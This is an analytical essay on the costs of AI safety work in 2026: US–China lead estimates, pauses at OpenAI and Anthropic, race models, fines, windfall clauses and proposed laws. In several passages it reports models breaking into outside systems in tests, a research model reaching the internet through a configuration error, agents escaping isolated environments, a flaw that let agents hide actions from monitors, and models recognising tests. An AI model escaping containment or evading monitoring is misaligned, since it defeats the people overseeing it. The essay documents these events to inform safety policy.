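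Such statements are easy to make, and others point the opposite way. The think tank that tested coding models ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers such an event unlikely in the near term. The draft export controls that two ministries proposed in October 2026 are better evidence of willingness to bear the cost. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, they would ban exports of AI that is highly skilled at cyberattacks, escaping its test environment or copying itself. Chinese companies would lose foreign users under such a ban, although Beijing may also want it for trade and security reasons.

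China is much less willing to slow its own progress. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, also finds the timing suspicious, because cheap Chinese models were taking business from American companies. But she thinks the American companies' safety concerns are genuine too.

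So both sides may be partly right. Chinese developers seem increasingly willing to pay for safeguards against misuse, but there is little sign that they would accept a long delay. The next question is how long a delay the United States could tolerate if Chinese developers did not accept one.

### How large the lead is

Most estimates put China four to nine months behind, but they measure different things.

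| Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | 6 to 9 months | A political judgement about the two countries |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Best Chinese and American models on dozens of tests |
| CAISI, overall | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 and an American model of December 2025 |
| CAISI, cyberattacks | About 4 months | GLM-5.2 and an American model of February 2026 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Just over 4 months | Best open-weight models and closed American ones |

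Mozilla's figure compares open-weight models with closed ones. An excellent open-weight model from an American company would shrink the gap without bringing China any closer, and a closed Chinese model wouldn't count. The figure is therefore a poor measure of America's lead over China, though a good guide to how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a given ability.

The measured gap also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at cyberattacks but was clearly behind it on a software test that CAISI kept private. Developers can train on public test questions, sometimes by accident, so public tests may make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. All these comparisons leave out American companies' unreleased models.

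ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, and pick up ideas from their researchers. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and their progress would probably slow too.

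Even without that effect, a modest slowdown would take years to erase the lead. The table shows how many months China would take to catch up, assuming that the two countries now move at the same pace and that China maintains it and spends nothing extra on safety.

| Cut in American pace | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 6.5 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 67 | 108 | 150 |
| 20% | 20 | 33 | 45 |
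| 50% | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Complete stop | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |

Sacks's argument is strong against a long, one-sided pause but weak against ordinary safeguards. If both countries were advancing at the same pace and monitoring and testing then slowed American companies by 6%, China would need nine years to close a gap of six and a half months. The paces may not be equal, but if China is already moving faster, it will catch up eventually whether or not American companies adopt the safeguards.

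Giving computing power to safety may reduce a developer's lead even less, because the delay doesn't keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If progress depended only on computing power, a company that began giving 20% of it to safety would reach each new level of ability about 2.4 months late. Giving a third would make it about 4.4 months late, which would use up a four-month lead but not one of six and a half months.

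Keeping the lead wouldn't protect the United States from a careless follower. Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right and China stays about six months behind, Chinese developers will have equally capable agents within 12 to 18 months of his warning. At least some will probably be open-weight, so whoever downloads them will control their safeguards.

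## How safety spending changes training and release dates

A developer that slows down for safety usually postpones a particular training run or launch rather than training every model a few per cent more slowly. The cost depends on which run or launch it postpones.

### Where a delay can fall

A developer may delay pre-training until it can protect the new model's parameters from theft or has better ways of aligning it. At first, nearly all of the burden falls on the developer, because its existing products stay on sale and customers notice nothing. But every later step is also delayed unless the developer can shorten one of them.

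A developer may pause a reinforcement learning run while it makes its research systems more secure. It can save the half-trained model and resume training later, so it loses little work. But it has to find other work for the run's chips and staff at short notice, and later releases may slip.

A developer can also keep a finished model from its own staff until it has tested the model, which leaves researchers without a better assistant in the meantime. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000, according to *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026). Waiting for a new model costs less than those sums, because staff can keep using the previous one.

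A week's delay is probably most expensive just before release, when the developer has paid for the whole model but earns nothing from it. Customers also wait longer for a better product. The developer's own research need not slow down, because its staff can use the unreleased model to build the next one. A company could therefore hold back a release for months and still pull further ahead. The delay would protect the public from people who might misuse the model, but not from a model that breaks out of the company's own systems.

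Customers may also face interruptions after launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the monitoring on its Astra model will sometimes stop legitimate work. When that happens, a ChatGPT user may have to review an action before the model continues, while an API customer's task ends.

Safety work delays a launch only if nothing else would have held it up for as long. If engineers spend six weeks building a secure computing cluster while other staff spend eight weeks preparing the training data, the cluster doesn't delay the launch. Some delays aren't part of the alignment tax. A commenter on *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* points out that even a developer with no concern for extreme risks has reason to hold back a model that is insecure or full of bugs.

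### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed work on their most capable models in the second half of 2026.

| Developer | What it held back | Start or announcement | Length | Position on 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold by 18 August | Not published | Restarted 28 August |
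| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | September | 11 days | Restarted 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Open-ended | No new date reported |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until it detects misuse better | In force |
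| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to develop later ones | Announced 30 November | 14 days for each model | In force |

OpenAI's slowdown became public on 7 August, when the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, which determines the safeguards a model needs, required it to slow Astra's development until those safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

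Eleven days later OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, citing the July break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. Staff used the pause to upgrade security and monitoring. Smaller training runs then continued under stricter controls, partly to see how the models behaved before OpenAI risked the largest run.

The August pause seems to have had little effect on the next launch. Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (刘, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the company's first warning. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the large training run it held back until 28 August was for future versions.

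OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. When testers used tricks to get round the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI ran these tests itself. It also credits several long-running projects for Astra's alignment, so the weeks of delay can't account for all of the improvement.

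The security work was less successful. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause covered internal use as well as reinforcement learning. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from isolated areas, moved between systems and reached the internet, so the August upgrades had left serious weaknesses.

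The September pause also benefited outsiders. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool in widely used web software, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was ready to resume. The company says its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but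 they had not verified this.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, not the security of the systems around it. KTVU reports that the company made the decision on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The halt could cost more than an 11-day pause, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and had given no date for selling it.

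Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved pre-training from November to January to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters. He said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety projects and set up computing systems that make the parameters harder to steal, according to Scripps News.

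Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and he doesn't want to give up its benefits.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. Anthropic's new 14-day rule addresses a different danger, that AI systems might improve their successors faster than people can check them. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, staff can't use it in research on future models, except for safety work.

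The 14-day wait should cost much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers still have the previous model. If the new one would make them work faster by a fraction g, the delay is

wait × g ÷ (1 + g)

A 14-day wait delays research by a little over two days if the new model would make researchers 20% faster, and by seven days if it would double their speed. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay research by 10 to 15 days with a 20% gain and by 30 to 45 days if the model doubled their speed. The delay therefore grows as AI does more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks people most need time to check it.

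### What rivals did in the same months

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies during tests. The day after OpenAI announced its August pause, Constantin reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic could still have held back particular experiments, but it did not announce a comparable pause in training at the time.

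Both companies then kept releasing models. Anthropic updated its Opus, Mythos and Fable models in the months before its November announcement. Three days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

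Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, the development Amodei wants to slow.

Other developers kept releasing models when one paused, but these events don't show that they sped up to take advantage of the pause. Google must have started work on its autumn models well before it knew how long OpenAI would pause, and it released all four before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. OpenAI announced its first pause in training when the pause was over or nearly over. A rival could hardly have changed its training plans in response and released the resulting model within a few weeks.

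It is also unclear why Anthropic changed its position between August and November. OpenAI's example may have made a delay more acceptable, as the "Race to the Top" would predict. But either of two other developments could have led to the same decision. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. OpenAI's second security failure had also shown how hard it is to contain a capable model.

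To measure how rivals react when a company pauses, researchers would need to compare the dates each rival had planned for training, testing and release before the pause with the actual dates. If a rival cut testing to launch a month early, that would be good evidence of a race. Release dates alone can't show this, because outsiders can't tell whether a company kept to its schedule or rushed to meet it.

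In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could explain some of the change, since a program can run thousands of questions overnight. But it would help less with dangers that testers find only by exploring, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were discovered two months into testing.

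This pressure may remain despite the 2026 delays, which mostly followed break-ins or direct evidence of dangerous abilities. The 2025 reports, by contrast, concerned routine testing, when nothing had gone badly wrong. A company might hurry in normal times and slow down after an accident. Even in August, OpenAI went from its first public warning about Astra to a launch in less than four weeks, although it had started testing before the warning.

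### The price of six weeks

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, and the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that.

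Capability offers another way to express the loss. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Six weeks of that progress is

15 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.7 points

This is the same estimate in different units, so it doesn't confirm the first one. Both assume the launch slips by the full six weeks and rivals keep their usual pace. The estimate in points also assumes Anthropic's models improve at the same rate as the best model from any developer.

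The real loss could be smaller, because research continues while a large training run is delayed. Staff can test ideas on smaller models and use what they learn to improve the large one. If this recovered two of the six weeks, the loss would be about 1.2 points. OpenAI's smaller runs in August will have had some of the same benefit, although OpenAI also used them to check its safeguards.

The loss could also be larger. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year ago, an average over recent years may understate how much progress six weeks would bring. At 30 points a year, the delay would mean a loss of 3.5 points. A delayed model also starts helping with research on its successor later, so some of the loss carries over.

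How much a delay reduces a developer's lead depends on how long its rivals are delayed too. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. If each day of pausing had delayed its next model by a day, Anthropic's six-week delay would set it back only 17 days relative to OpenAI. It would lose the full 42 days to a rival that didn't pause. OpenAI's delay was probably shorter than 25 days, since it kept some work going and the two pauses may have affected different models.

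A single delay also sets a developer back far less than a recurring one. Suppose a developer starts a new model every six months. Waiting six extra weeks once leaves it six weeks behind its old schedule, while waiting six extra weeks before every model leaves it 24 weeks behind by the fourth. Anthropic can reuse its new secure computers for later models, so that part of the delay shouldn't recur. But if each generation needs a higher standard of alignment, alignment work may delay each one.

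The lost sales are easier to estimate in dollars, though only roughly. According to 刘, Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the next model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $750 million in revenue. This estimate leaves out growth since July and the separate pause in releases. The pause could cost more because it affects models closer to going on sale.

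Investors don't seem to have been alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, ABC News reports. Prices can move for many reasons in a day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

### Doubts about the stated reasons

Outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly. Some online commentators quoted by 刘 suspected that OpenAI's August announcement was marketing, and one wondered whether other developers would start blaming safety for disappointing results. OpenAI had some reason to want a flattering explanation, since its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, disappointing some shareholders, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

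The same figures also mean that a deliberate delay was more expensive, so they don't settle the matter. The evidence that OpenAI had real problems to fix is better. Its models had broken into another company, and METR and Redwood Research independently found weaknesses in its systems. This makes the stated reasons plausible but doesn't show how much of the delay they caused.

Other critics object that a company shouldn't make this decision. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, the security consultant John Strand complains that AI developers warned everyone else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier and then failed to adopt them. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, thinks limits on legitimate customers make matters worse because criminals can already use open-weight models with similar abilities. British and American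 government tests of Kimi K3 suggest that he overstates the similarity, but his objection will be stronger if open-weight models catch up.

Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option of a pause. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, raised the more cynical objection that this would be convenient for a business whose billions in revenue would keep coming in. The objection is fair for a pause that binds everyone, since that would protect whichever developer was selling the most at the time. It applies less well to the November delay, because Anthropic's rivals can use those six weeks to win its customers.

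A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that the announcement involved more than a delay, since Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capability work to safety. A company that only wanted an excuse for a late training run would not need to do that. Embedded evaluators could check more directly by comparing the company's original schedule with what it did and reporting whether the run would have been ready in November.

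### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies chose to delay in 2026, although their written policies let them take rivals into account. The policy that replaced Anthropic's pause pledge in February 2026 calls for a pause only if the company judges that it is leading the race and that the risk is "material", according to Mentat, a website that summarises AI news. Anthropic kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons and its board's oversight of safety, but Mentat objects that none of these can now force the company to stop.

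Anthropic's defence was that one company's pause achieves little while others carry on. This argument is much stronger when there are many developers than when there are two. Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two developers, the chance that at least one does so is 9.75%, and a pause by one lowers it to 5%. The pause would have to almost double the other developer's risk to cancel that gain. With ten developers, one pause lowers the total only from 40% to 37%, and a modest increase in the others' risk could cancel the gain.

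Anthropic has long had another reason not to fall behind. *The Checklist*, an earlier plan written from the company's point of view, says that its ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. After a year-long pause, the company might be studying models that no longer resembled the most dangerous ones. This seems a good reason to avoid long pauses, but it is a weak reason to avoid a six-week pause, during which the company can still study its existing models.

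Anthropic's promise to pause applies only if it thinks its lead is large enough, so the promise is weakest in a close race. A developer with a large lead has time to pause and might do so without a promise. In the Armstrong model, a developer with a small lead is under the most pressure to cut safety, which is when a binding promise would change its behaviour. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom think its lead is large enough for the promise to apply. If every developer adopted the same policy, at most one would have to pause at any time, and perhaps none would if each believed another was ahead.

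Anthropic's November delay shows that a company may slow down even without a large lead or a rule that forces it to. However, the delay gives rivals less assurance than a promise would. They know Anthropic intends to wait until January, but not what it would do if one of them released a much better model in December.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will delay a model or add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But since April 2025 the framework has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

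This makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already download a model that will plan a cyberattack, a second company's refusals protect fewer people and still get in the way of its honest customers. The reasoning fails for a model that acts against its operators' wishes. A rival's uncontrolled system doesn't make OpenAI's any less harmful, and two such systems are worse than one. OpenAI distinguishes these two dangers in its plans for Astra, so it could limit the clause to misuse.

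OpenAI also said that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That prevents a race all the way to the bottom, but it ties the standard to the least careful developer. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 50% of attempts at misuse and another's stop 95%. If the second company only has to stay ahead of the first, it could drop to 60% and still keep its promise. A third company with the same policy could then cite both of them to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

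In August 2026 the framework led OpenAI to slow Astra even though its rivals hadn't slowed down. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Whether OpenAI keeps the clause will matter most when a rival releases a model as capable as Astra with weaker safeguards, because OpenAI would then have to choose between its customers and its original standard.

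## Ways to lower the cost or make rivals share it

A developer that skips safety work avoids the alignment tax and gains an advantage over rivals that pay it. Researchers can make the tax smaller. Fines, rewards and profit-sharing can reduce the gain from avoiding it, and shared rules can get more developers to pay it.

### Sharing safety methods

Publishing a safety method lowers the tax for other developers. Anthropic needed several redesigns to make its weapons classifiers cheap to run, but another developer can start from the final design. Suppose a method costs $50 million to discover and $2 million to copy. Five developers would spend $250 million in total if each discovered it separately, but $58 million if one published it and the other four copied it.

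The publisher still pays its $50 million, so each developer would rather someone else published first. The publisher does benefit if its work makes rivals safer, because an accident at one of them could bring regulation on every developer.

A developer that copies another's safety method mostly saves the one-off cost of research. It still has to test the method on its own models and pay for the computing power it uses. Developers also have a reason to keep quiet about methods that make a model both safer and more useful, although rivals would adopt those most readily.

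### Automating safety research

AI systems could reduce the cost further by doing safety research themselves. Anthropic's 14-day rule gives this work a small head start, because staff can use a new model for security and safety research as soon as the company confirms it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

AI may speed up other research more than safety research. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not as quickly as it could advance pre-training. He thinks a flood of pre-training advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

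If he is right, safety work could take less time while the time-to-deployment tax rises. Suppose a new model needs 12 months of capability research and 12 months of safety research, done at the same time, so safety adds no delay. AI then makes the capability research four times as fast and the safety research twice as fast. The capability research now takes three months and the safety research takes six, so safety delays the model by three months.

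Pre-training research may be easier to automate than safety research because researchers can check an idea by measuring how well the model predicts text. Safety researchers have no equally simple score, and Pachocki expects their audits to become less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

Developers may also spend part of the savings on going faster, as they do in Gan's scenario. How much they spend this way can depend on how a safety law is written. If the law sets how safe a model must be, a developer that meets the standard can put all the savings into capabilities. A law that instead sets the share of the research budget that goes to safety would direct the savings to more safety work, whether or not that work is useful.

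### Fines and rewards

A fine reduces the gain from skipping safety work. In the invented example of the accounting assistant, safety work cost the developer $16.5 million more than it saved in accident costs. If inspectors catch a quarter of the developers that skip the work, a fine of more than $66 million would make skipping it more expensive, on average, than doing it.

Developers can also punish or reward each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds both options to the SAFE/UNSAFE race. In that race, when unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for all developers once the risk of disaster passes 33%, but safe behavior spreads only above 78%.

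A punishing developer always plays SAFE. If its rival plays UNSAFE, it slows the rival in the next round, at some cost to its own speed. It might report misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refuse to collaborate. When both lose the same amount of speed and the prize matters much more than sales, the paper's payoffs imply that safety spreads in a long race if

p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2 × cut)

Here p is the risk of disaster, s is the unsafe developer's normal speed and the cut is the speed each developer loses.

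| Cut | Unsafe developer's speed | Punisher's speed | Risk above which safety spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 33% |

Mild punishment achieves little because it only delays the unsafe developer's win. If punishment stops unsafe developers completely, they can't win the prize against a punisher, so safety spreads wherever it is better for everyone. Once every developer is safe, nobody has to punish anyone.

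Punishment slows useful work too much when it is strong, takes little from the punisher and targets a small danger. If a punisher can slow an unsafe rival to below its own speed and lose nothing by doing so, it wins every race between them, and safety spreads even if the risk of disaster is only 10%. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, two safe developers win 50 each per round, while two unsafe ones would have averaged 67.5. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They count only the developers' own winnings, so the loss would shrink or disappear if disasters also harmed outsiders.

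Government fines can punish careless developers heavily at little cost to their careful rivals, because taxpayers pay for enforcement. Fines can therefore work better than punishment by competitors, but they also make over-regulation easier.

Rewards don't have this problem in the model. A rewarding developer gives up some speed to help a safe rival go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If the rival gains more speed than the helper loses, two such developers can both end up faster. When both are 50% faster, safety spreads once the risk exceeds 67%, instead of 78%. An unsafe developer still beats a safe one, so safety spreads only when two safe developers earn more than three times as much as two unsafe ones. Rewards therefore can't push developers into a safe outcome that is worse for them.

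However, in the model, faster progress by safe developers has no downside. If safety research needs time to catch up with capabilities in general, rewards that speed up the most careful developers could still add to the danger. Subsidising computing power can make a race less safe in a similar way.

### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause is a developer's promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits it makes from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. It also reduces the gain from winning a race.

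In the model by Bova and colleagues, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, d, measures how a developer feels about the donation. At 0, the donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The clause makes developers behave as though their enmity towards each other were multiplied by

(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

The table shows the effect on a race with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 and a donation enmity of 0.4. The payoffs include the value each team places on the donation.

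| Share donated | Chance of disaster | Leader's average payoff | Second team's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Even the leader gains from giving away 90% of its prize, because without the clause it would probably cause a disaster and get nothing. Bova and colleagues find that joining benefits developers in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. If developers join before anyone has a clear lead, a well-designed clause can in theory guarantee full safety and leave them all better off. They rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

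These results depend on developers caring about where the money goes. If d is 1, as it would be for a company that values only its own profits, the multiplier is also 1 and the clause changes nothing. The money would therefore have to go to causes that rivals or their staff value.

A developer might also prefer that others sign while it does not. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, so that no developer gives up its profits alone. But this lets any one developer block the arrangement by refusing to join.

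Enforcement would also be difficult, since a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts. The promise has probably become more expensive to make. It costs little while extreme profits seem remote, but investors who value an AI company at more than a trillion dollars presumably already expect very large profits.

### Five principles for a law

Legislation increases the number of developers who pay. In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a US law covering companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News describes in detail:

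1. Developers would assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
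5. Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without meeting matching standards of safety and security.

Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The largest developers already do much of the testing, so the first two principles would cost them little. The principles would matter more for companies that test less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports both principles but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

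Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. If each generation of models helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait six, however fast everything else becomes. Those rates are still two and three times the pace of a developer that trains a new generation every six months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The agency could extend the wait, but only if it noticed the acceleration in time.

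The wait would also slow some developers more than others. Suppose the leader's new model would double the speed of its research, while a rival's would add only 20%. By the formula given earlier, a 75-day wait would set the leader back about 38 days and the rival about 13, so the lead would shrink by 25 days. A developer too far behind to have a qualifying model would lose no time.

Congress may not pass such a law soon, because Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans even if they all voted together. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as making companies protect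 their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. Every American frontier developer would then have to pay for the kind of security that Anthropic delayed its own training to improve.

### Regulators who make mistakes

Officials who can block a model may block a harmless one or let a dangerous one through. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous and testers judge each model correctly 90% of the time. Officials would then block nine dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be harmless, and one dangerous model would get through.

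Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think case-by-case decisions are bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. A ban would avoid some of these judgements, but officials would still have to decide which systems it covers.

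A high burden of proof protects developers from wrongful bans but makes the release of dangerous models more likely. A draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October takes this approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could stop the release.

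Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes many of Amodei's principles but says in Common Dreams that this weaker draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, a step the essay mostly opposes. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies". As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and publicly asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

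### Rules that protect large companies

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

The first objection has some merit, because fixed safety costs burden small companies most. Established companies also have the most experience with tests and audits, so legislators may copy what those companies already do.

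Amodei's reply is to limit the rules to companies at or near the frontier. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the proposed act would require a company to maintain the ability to restrict or shut down an AI system only if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million a year. Most start-ups would be exempt. The burden would still be heavier for a company just over the revenue limit than for a giant, since a $20 million safety programme would take 4% of $500 million but about 0.15% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

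Exemptions for small companies can also leave out capable models. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below the limit, yet its GLM-5.2 probably led all open-weight models at its release. Rules based on what a model can do would cover such models, but they would also cover some of the small companies that the exemption was meant to protect.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose judging each rule by whether it applies only to work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, imposes little cost if the danger turns out to be small, and avoids putting careful developers or countries at a disadvantage. They also want rules to avoid creating an agency that could concentrate power in a few companies. They aren't certain that slowing AI development is worth the risk of bad regulation, so they prefer preparations that would be useful either way.

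### A shared limit on capability

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a set level of capability until they can monitor AI well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, support shared standards so that companies can be cautious without falling behind. They say the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI didn't know whether other developers were working to comparable standards. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in 2023 that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year.

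A limit like this reduces the gain from skipping safety work, because extra speed doesn't help a developer that isn't allowed to go further. If each developer has to meet the safety condition itself, the first to solve monitoring is also the first allowed to continue. Developers could still race to the limit, so it has to be set well before the point where development becomes dangerous.

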